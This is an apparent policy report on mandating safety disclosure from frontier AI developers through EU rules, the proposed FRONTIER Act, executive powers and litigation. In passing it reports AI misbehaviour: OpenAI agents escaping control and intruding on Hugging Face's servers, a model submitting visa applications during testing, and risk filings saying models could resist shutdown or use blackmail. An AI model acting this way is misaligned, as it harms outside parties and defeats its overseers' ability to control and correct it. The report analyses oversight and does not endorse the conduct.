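The law left most of the detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the chapter agree to write a framework covering four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to give the AI Office a report on each model.

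The European code sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. Signatories must report stolen weights even if no one is hurt, so a regulator would learn of such a theft earlier than under California's or New York's statute.

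On 18 July 2025 the Commission published guidelines explaining which models and companies it thinks the Act covers. Under the guidelines, for instance, a business that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Like DIGIT's filing date, this is the regulator's reading of the law. The guidelines help companies predict how the Commission will act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

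**What signing does.** Under the Act, a provider may rely on the code to show that it meets its duties until official European standards replace it. The Commission and a board of member-state representatives confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was adequate for this purpose. According to the code's own text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But a signatory can point to a method that the regulator has already accepted, and the AI Office concentrates on whether the company follows it.

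OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The code is legally voluntary, but a company that refuses it must still meet every duty in the Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may face more requests for information.

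The Commission could not formally enforce the duties during the first year they applied, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information from a provider. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company before sending one. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, and its access may extend to source code. It can then require the company to comply or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine companies that break the rules or give misleading answers. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

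The Act as adopted in 2024 also let the Commission replace the code with common rules if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The Commission would adopt these rules through an implementing act, a binding measure made under powers in an existing law, and companies could not opt out of them. This power gives developers some reason to keep the code credible, since they could lose their choice of how to comply if it is weak. But that works only if the Commission is willing to use the power, and it judged the code adequate before any company had reported under it.

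### The FRONTIER Act, job by job

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bring delegation to US federal law by dividing the work among Congress, the Commerce Department and private checkers.

| Job | What Congress would fix | What the Commerce Department would decide | What private checkers would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is covered | Training above 10^26 operations, with higher tiers for large and very large developers | Whether to raise the thresholds | No role |
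| Safety frameworks | The topics, and the duty of large developers to publish and follow a framework | Minimum requirements for frameworks | Audit compliance every year; for very large developers, also judge whether the framework is adequate |
| Model reports | The contents, due at or before release | Formats, redaction procedures, and which changes to a model require a new report | No role in approving the report |
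| Incident reports | Four kinds of event and a 72-hour deadline | Any extra information a report must contain | No role |
| Halting a model | The test of imminent catastrophic risk, time limits and court review | Whether to issue an order | Refer urgent cases within 72 hours |

The bill defines a large developer as one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. In statements published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's supporters argue that basing coverage on research spending lets smaller companies get on with building products.

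The federal bill's list of reportable incidents is broader than the states' lists. It covers any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face would very probably qualify. But this improvement doesn't depend on delegation, because the sponsors wrote it into the statute and California's legislators could have done the same.

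Congress would also set the standard for judging a developer's safety work, and California has no comparable test. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

**Commerce Department rules.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to issue three sets of rules. One would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, another would govern the licensing of independent verifiers, and the third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new disclosures. The Under Secretary would have to use notice-and-comment rulemaking and to review the framework requirements every year.

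According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers' frameworks must conform to the department's minimum requirements. But section 4 of the bill, which creates the duty to publish a framework and the penalties for violating it, lists the required topics without mentioning those minimums. A developer could argue that it had complied by covering every topic, though Congress could close this gap with one sentence.

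The department would also receive more information than California does, because a developer that redacts a published report under section 4 would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. California's SB 53 only requires the company to keep the original.

Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it was following its own framework. Very large developers would also need a licensed, independent private verifier to judge whether the framework and the safeguards were adequate. King compares the two jobs to marking an essay, where a marker can see at a glance that a student has answered the question but needs much longer to decide whether the argument holds up.

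The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done, or intended to do, about any recommendations. Within another week, the verifier would give its opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would also publish each assessment, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The bill itself requires the developer to respond to the verifier's recommendations but not to carry them out. The department would decide by rule when corrective action becomes compulsory.

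King expects competition between verifiers to attract former AI company engineers and other specialists whom government might struggle to hire. He cites a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. A verifier that did poor work could lose its reputation and its licence.

Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and may prefer a lenient one to a good one. FRONTIER would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. ARI does not think that is enough. It points out that no healthy market for verifiers exists yet, so it would have government examiners do all the verification at first. Private verifiers could later help check whether companies follow their frameworks, but only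 the government would ever judge whether a framework is adequate. ARI would also route the fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one client and, in a mature market, have the government assign a second verifier to each developer.

FRONTIER and ARI also differ on liability. FRONTIER would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. ARI would let that protection shrink as verifiers took over more of the work, because a verifier that cannot be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful. ARI's argument is stronger, at least until verifiers have a record that buyers and regulators can judge.

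### Rival federal designs and the latest status

The federal proposals also differ in how much power they give the executive to stop a model. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. The sponsors' summary describes this as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

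Anthropic's draft bill would let only a federal judge halt a model. ARI's plan falls between that and FRONTIER's. Senior officials could act at once, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's version best protects companies against a mistaken or political order, but the public would be safest under FRONTIER's if a court could not assess the evidence in time. ARI's compromise seems more convincing than either, because the government could act in an emergency but would have to prove its case within days.

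Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would delegate more of the disclosure duty itself by letting the Commerce Department set the reporting thresholds. FRONTIER lists the four reportable events in its text, so Congress would have to amend the law to add another. The department could adjust its thresholds to collect reports of near misses once it knew which ones were informative. It could also set the thresholds so high that it received few reports.

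H.R. 9925 has made little progress. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Trahan was still reworking it in November. If it lapses with the current Congress, its supporters will have to start again in the next one. The Democrats won the midterm elections, and Diario Libre expects that result to bring closer scrutiny of AI development.

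### Too much power, or too little use of it

A broad mandate lets an official who dislikes the industry, or one company in it, impose demands that legislators never intended. It also lets an official who is friendly to the industry, or just busy, write weak rules or none.

Supporters of delegation answer the first worry by writing limits into the law. The sponsors' summary of FRONTIER calls the Under Secretary's rule-making authority "narrow", and on coverage it is. The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them, so no official could use the rules to extend the law to small companies. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

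King admits that under this limit, if better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the model could fall below the threshold and the Under Secretary could do nothing about it. He wants officials to be able to raise or lower the threshold, and would also let a model qualify through its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. He has found another gap in the company tiers, because a developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion but not yet sold anything would escape the verifier and, by the same logic, the large developer's duties. FRONTIER's sponsors guarded against overreach here by giving up much of the flexibility that delegation is supposed to provide.

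Other parts of the bill are less precise. "Acceptable" mitigation depends on weighing a model's expected benefits against a small chance of disaster, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Under Secretary would influence that judgement by deciding which verifiers' methods were good enough for a licence. An administration could therefore use licensing to make the standard much stricter or weaker without amending the statute.

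ARI proposes tighter limits. Congress would list five areas of risk in the statute, and the regulator could add areas but not remove them. No company would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so legislators would have to review how the regulator had used its power. The expiry date would also give companies a reason to wait and lobby, but nine years is long enough that few could ignore the rules in the meantime.

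The worry that a regulator will do nothing is harder to answer. FRONTIER sets deadlines for rules, but deadlines don't ensure that the rules are good. It matters more which duties would take effect without them. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and hire auditors one year after enactment, whether or not the department had finished its rules. But the duty to hire a verifier would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for clients. If the Under Secretary never licensed any, the largest developers would never have an independent assessment of whether their safeguards were adequate, which is the main thing the bill adds to the state laws.

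New York is better protected against an idle regulator. If DIGIT adopts no regulations, developers will still owe the frameworks, model reports and 72-hour notices that the legislature wrote into the RAISE Act. The EU's duties would also survive without a code, but they are so general that companies and the Commission could argue for years about what they require. Supporters of a detailed statute are therefore right that the essential duties should start without waiting for an official, and this applies particularly to FRONTIER's verifiers. A regulator is most useful for the parts that are likely to change, such as thresholds, test methods and the list of reportable events.

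Inaction would do the most damage if the federal law also stopped states from adding their own duties, as section 9 of the original bill would. ARI therefore opposes any preemption of state frontier AI laws unless the federal system meets five minimum conditions, including standards that the government sets and enforces.

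## The case for using powers the executive already has

Congress may take years to pass a law like the FRONTIER Act, if it ever does. People who favour using the executive's existing powers say that agencies can compel disclosure now under older statutes, and that a new one can come later. The Biden and Trump administrations have both tried this. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for frontier developers. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* (2024) presented the proposal as regulation in the absence of federal legislation. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic compulsory demands for safety records.

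Existing powers let officials act quickly and choose the questions when they issue a compulsory demand. A developer reporting an incident under SB 53 can give the date, a short description and little else. An investigator can ask for logs, internal messages and earlier warnings, and can ask again if the answers lack detail.

### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information about the industries that national defence depends on, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In October 2023 President Biden directed the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, to use that power on AI developers. On 26 January 2024, less than three months later and before the department had written a rule, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning powerful models.

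In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have turned this single survey into an ongoing reporting requirement. It would have covered any US company or person carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, as well as owners of computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies met these thresholds.

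Every quarter, a company would have emailed the bureau a notice of its current activities and its plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. If the answers were incomplete, it would have had 14 days to fix them, and it would have had 7 days to answer any follow-up questions. The questions had to cover:

- the company's training plans and how it protected training from sophisticated attackers;
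- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws, and what the company did about them;
- anything else that bore on the model's safety or on national security.

The bureau particularly wanted to know whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. A company that stopped training large models would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

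The government would have learned of a large model before its training began, whereas SB 53 requires no such advance notice. The department could also have updated the computing threshold without a new law. But the public would not have seen the answers, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

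The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. Trump could not repeal the Defense Production Act by himself, so a later president could start again, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

In June 2026 Trump himself returned to part of Biden's approach, signing an order that asks developers for early access to advanced models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) noted that both presidents' orders aimed to let the government see powerful models before the public did. But the new scheme is voluntary. It asks for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing the stricter draft after industry objected.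 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order, Fortune (2026) reported.

### What the FTC can demand

The FTC has three tools that could bring out safety information, and they differ in purpose and in how much the public learns.

| Tool | When the FTC can use it | What the company must do | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study order, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act | When it wants to understand an industry, even if it suspects no violation | Answer written questions, often within 45 days | Sometimes a staff report that combines companies' answers |
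| Civil investigative demand | When it is investigating a possible violation | Hand over documents, answer questions or give sworn testimony | Little, unless a case follows |
| Deception case | When it has reason to believe a company misled consumers about something important to them | Settle, or defend itself | The complaint and any final order |

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, a day after six of them signed a safety accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). An FTC official described the inquiry as industry-wide. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the inquiry includes METR, which had investigated incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

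On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The marketing material matters because deception law deals with what a company told its customers. If a developer advertised its safeguards as reliable while its own incident records showed otherwise, the FTC could build a case on that contradiction.

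On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By early November the FTC had taken no legal action against either developer, and being investigated does not mean that either did anything wrong.

The FTC says it used study orders under Section 6(b) in January 2024 to make Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI explain the partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. That study was about competition, but Section 6(b) lets the agency ask for much more. National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026), which discusses orders on personalised pricing, quotes the statute as allowing the FTC to require "annual or special" reports on a company's business and practices. Read literally, this would let the FTC ask every frontier developer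 for a yearly safety report, although a court might not accept so wide a use.

This would come closer than any other existing power to a general disclosure duty. A company could ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the order, and the FTC could sue a company that refused to answer. But the answers would be useful only if the FTC asked the right questions. In October 2026 the FTC said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from its 2024 pricing study because it had questioned consultancies rather than the businesses that set prices, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). An AI study could go wrong in the same way if officials asked about published policies but not test results.

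Deception law requires companies to be truthful in the claims they choose to make, and a developer that publishes nothing about its safety tests makes few claims to check. If deception law were the only mandate, a cautious company might say less. A deception case can still lead to a reporting duty for the company involved. In its privacy and data-security settlements, the FTC has often required years of compliance reports and outside assessments. It could seek the same from a frontier developer, but the settlement would not require anything of the developer's competitors.

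### An order aimed at state disclosure laws

Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 shows that a president can also use existing powers to reduce what developers must disclose. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and sought to limit funding to states whose AI laws the administration disliked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet networks, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

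The next day, FCC chair Brendan Carr promised to start a proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). The agency had already asked for comments in September on whether state AI laws get in the way of building communications networks. Industry groups urged it to override such laws under Section 253 of the Communications Act, which concerns state barriers to telecommunications service, according to PYMNTS. In response, 23 state attorneys general said their AI laws had nothing to do with telecommunications networks (Duane Morris, *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*).

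A year after the order, the FCC had not put a disclosure standard into force. A standard that required fuller reports than California's could give the whole country better information, but one that required little could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act and leave the public knowing less. The FCC's claim to authority over AI developers also looks weak, because training a model is not a communications service.

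The FTC carried out another part of the order in July 2026, when it released a policy statement for comment. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the order called for the agency to explain how the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The statement also covers companies that steer a model's answers toward undisclosed aims, such as an ideological agenda. A company might have to disclose such aims to avoid a deception charge, but it would not have to disclose its tests for biological or cyber risk.

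### What investors learn

Securities law already requires disclosure from any company that sells shares to the US public. Anthropic came under these rules when it filed publicly to list its shares on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also said models could resist being shut down or use blackmail to keep themselves running, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

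Companies have good reason to take these filings seriously, because investors who lose money can sue over false statements or important omissions. After listing, companies must also report every quarter and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify if it threatened the developer's business badly enough.

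But investors and the public need different information. A developer's small risk of helping someone cause a disaster might matter little to its expected share price but a great deal to everyone else. Companies also have a legal incentive to list everything that could go wrong, since the list protects them if a shareholder sues. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share listings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. A warning that a model might resist shutdown doesn't show how often it did so in tests, and a good system card is more useful for that. Private developers also do not have to file these disclosures.

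### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The best precedent for this approach comes from road safety. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles or cars with advanced driver assistance. NHTSA used its existing power to investigate vehicle safety defects, without a new law from Congress. Companies that failed to report faced fines of more than $20,000 a day.

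A company had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it. Serious crashes included those in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. Makers and operators of automated vehicles also reported minor crashes every month.

NHTSA published its first results in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank companies. The data did not show how far each company's cars had travelled, and Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla learned of crashes that other manufacturers might have missed. Incident reports from AI developers would have the same problem, because the developer that monitors its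 models most closely will have the most to report.

The reports also led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software in October 2024. Four of them described crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA also enforced the duty to report. In 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her, and Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision.

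Under Trump, NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report a serious crash, and a driver-assistance crash no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle needed towing. The order had always let companies ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of crashes confidential, which made some of the published data hard to interpret.

The crash order is strong evidence that an agency can create a lasting and largely public reporting duty without a new statute. The order survived a change of president, though in a weaker form. But NHTSA started with advantages that no AI regulator has. Congress had given it a safety law written for motor vehicles, it already employed defect investigators, and crashes were easy to recognise. The FTC would have to fit AI safety into consumer protection, and the Commerce Department would have to fit it into defence supply. Either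 agency would also have to decide what counts as an incident.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's main alternative is for companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

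The text fits on one page. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), each company promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
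- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee that oversees the teams doing the checking.

Critics sometimes underrate the case for the Accord. Five of the leading US developers and the main maker of AI chips accepted the same commitments on one day, without a dispute over preemption or compelled speech. Model developers decide how to control their models and can change the controls as soon as they find a better method.

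The companies also promised outside audits, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53. According to iDNES.cz, they agreed in later talks with the administration to create the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and the White House said the companies wanted the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. If the companies keep to that schedule, they will have outside auditors at work well before Illinois requires its first audits in 2028.

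No law requires developers that signed the Accord to keep to it. Trump calls it "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for breaking it, and a developer that did not sign has made no commitment under it. None of the four layers is itself a report to the public. The companies' uneven record of keeping their Seoul promises is another reason for doubt.

If a signatory falsely told customers that it followed the Accord, the FTC could still take legal action against it for deception. The agency built much of its privacy enforcement the same way, by holding companies to their own privacy policies. Such enforcement would depend on the FTC's willingness to act and on companies making claims specific enough to disprove.

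The administration may build on the Accord. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve oversee risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Unlike the Accord, both agencies are backed by statute and can punish firms that ignore them.

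Ten days after the signing, the administration went further when its task force told all AI companies to report security incidents and fix them. The task force was responding to Anthropic, which had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website during testing. The task force called reporting and fixing incidents a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalty for failing to comply, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

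The obligation may not be a legal one, since the task force's charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards, Hindustan Times reports. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the system for receiving these reports, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Its report to Trump is due 120 days after that meeting, in mid-February 2027.

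Companies may well comply anyway, since few want to quarrel with the White House or lose government business. But a developer could stay silent about an incident it thought embarrassing and hard to detect, at little legal risk. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, by contrast, rested on a statute that expressly lets the president require reports, and the task force could have asked Trump to use it.

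### Confidential answers and short-lived orders

Most of what officials obtain through existing powers stays in government files. Defenders of this approach can fairly reply that companies answer more candidly in private, and that some details of a dangerous model would help attackers. California also keeps its incident reports confidential, but outside researchers can examine the published frameworks and model reports. If the Commerce Department's rule had taken effect alone, researchers would have had nothing new to examine, and neither would state legislators deciding whether to pass stricter laws.

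The other weakness is that a duty based on a president's order can disappear when that president leaves office. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department might have protected the reporting duty better by finishing its rule, since a final rule is harder to undo than an order, but it took more than ten months just to publish a proposal. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's co-sponsor, made a related criticism of Trump's task force, saying it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

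Discretion also lets officials choose their targets. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's warning to investors that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as a victim, and OpenAI received a similar demand from the FTC on the same day, so nothing public shows that the agency singled Anthropic out. Still, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force. He told Reuters in September, before his agency sent its demands, that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions and not acting on their own. A developer could reasonably worry that politics would affect how he used the FTC's powers.

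Relying on existing powers could reduce disclosure. If a company that reports an incident promptly can expect a demand for its executives' testimony, while a quieter competitor escapes notice, its lawyers will advise it to report less. A statute reduces this problem by making every covered developer report the same kinds of events. Existing powers work better as a supplement, for asking what a developer left out of a required report or investigating an incident the statute does not cover.

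## The case for courts and lawsuits

When a company gives an agency incomplete answers, the agency may have to ask a judge to order better ones. People who favour courts argue that lawsuits under existing laws can bring out records that no reporting form covers. They also expect a developer that could be liable for the harm it causes to look for dangers without waiting for an official to tell it to. By 2026, state attorneys general and lawyers for injured people were testing this argument against OpenAI. The case that matters most for disclosure is the one California filed on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack.

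### How a lawsuit brings information out

Most of the information comes from discovery, in which each side can demand documents, send written questions, and question employees under oath. If a company holds something back, the other side can ask the judge to order the company to hand it over. If the company disobeys, the judge can fine it or let the jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt its case.

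Plaintiffs can ask a court to order disclosure early in a case. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a plaintiff using the name Jane Doe asked a court to make OpenAI preserve one user's complete chat logs and give them to her. She also asked for some discovery before the court considered a preliminary injunction. Outsiders usually see documents obtained this way only when a lawyer attaches them to a court filing or shows them to a jury.

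If a company settles or loses a lawsuit, the settlement or injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) can also require it to report regularly, accept an outside monitor or publish documents.

Sometimes a state has enough bargaining power to get such terms without a new law or a lawsuit. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises charities, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI, so the company needed him not to oppose its corporate restructuring in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, he signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. These were substantial concessions, but outsiders learn nothing from an internal committee's review unless the company publishes the results.

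Fear of liability can lead to disclosure even if nobody sues. In California, a manufacturer may be liable for failing to warn customers about a risk that it knew about or could have discovered with the science of the time. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI under both strict liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless, and negligence, which does. A developer that expects many such claims has a reason to test its models and publish warnings before those claims are filed.

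British Columbia's government has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If a court accepted that claim, developers would have a reason to alert the police in similar cases.

Failure-to-warn law protects customers better than bystanders, though. Hugging Face had not chosen to use OpenAI's experimental agents, and a warning label on ChatGPT would not have kept those agents out of Hugging Face's servers.

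### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the standard comparison of lawsuits and rules, the economist Steven Shavell asked which would do more to make people take sensible precautions. His answer depended on who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm could pay for the damage, whether that party might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell wrote about accidents in general, but his comparison applies to safety tests and warnings because they are also precautions.

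Shavell argued that liability has an advantage over regulation when a company understands a risk better than the regulator does. The regulator may demand too much or too little, whereas a company that has to pay for accidents can use its own knowledge to choose precautions. Frontier developers seem to have this kind of knowledge, since they have the models and logs and employ most of the specialists. But Shavell made an exception for risks that take expensive research to understand, because a single company may gain too little from the research to pay for it.

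Loss of control looks like one of those risks. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the complaint that opened the state's suit, California Attorney General Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Developers have better access to the evidence, but that access is of little use if they don't look at it.

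Developers' limited ability to pay for damage favours regulation over lawsuits. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 5,000. It prevents $200 million in expected harm, so it is worth its cost to society. But a developer with $300 billion in assets can't lose more than that in court. The safeguard saves the developer only $60 million in expected liability, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it, and a smaller developer would save even less.

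The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a small harm through a failure that could have caused a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay for that risk after a near miss, because it could never afford the damages from an actual catastrophe. Under this approach, the Hugging Face attack could cost OpenAI far more than Hugging Face lost. The proposal addresses Shavell's point well in theory, but US courts usually limit punitive damages to a small multiple of the actual loss, so judges or legislators would have to change the law considerably.

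A company may also avoid a lawsuit because its victims don't know who harmed them or can't prove it. Even after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI took four days to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. An organisation with a weaker security team might never have traced the attack to a developer. If a terrorist used a model to help make a weapon, the developer's part would be even harder to prove, and the developer would blame the terrorist.

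Shavell argued that liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts spend money only when someone sues, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones. This saving is large for an activity like driving, which has millions of participants, but small for frontier AI, since the Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that its proposed reporting rule would cover at most 15 companies. Supervising so few might cost less than suing several of them, given that the complaint against OpenAI alone lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta.

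Shavell concluded that society often needs both regulation and liability. He also warned that if following the rules were enough to escape liability, companies would have no reason to do more than the rules required. For frontier developers, his factors favour regulation most strongly for catastrophes, where no company could pay for the harm. Lawsuits are better suited to moderate harms with an identifiable victim, such as the Hugging Face attack.

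### California's suit against OpenAI

Before suing OpenAI, California Attorney General Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena for information in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that he then made the subpoena public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

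OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company has briefed the Attorney General's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

One of the suit's two claims uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured people that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but it did not follow its internal policies.

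The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court had ruled on either claim when the article appeared.

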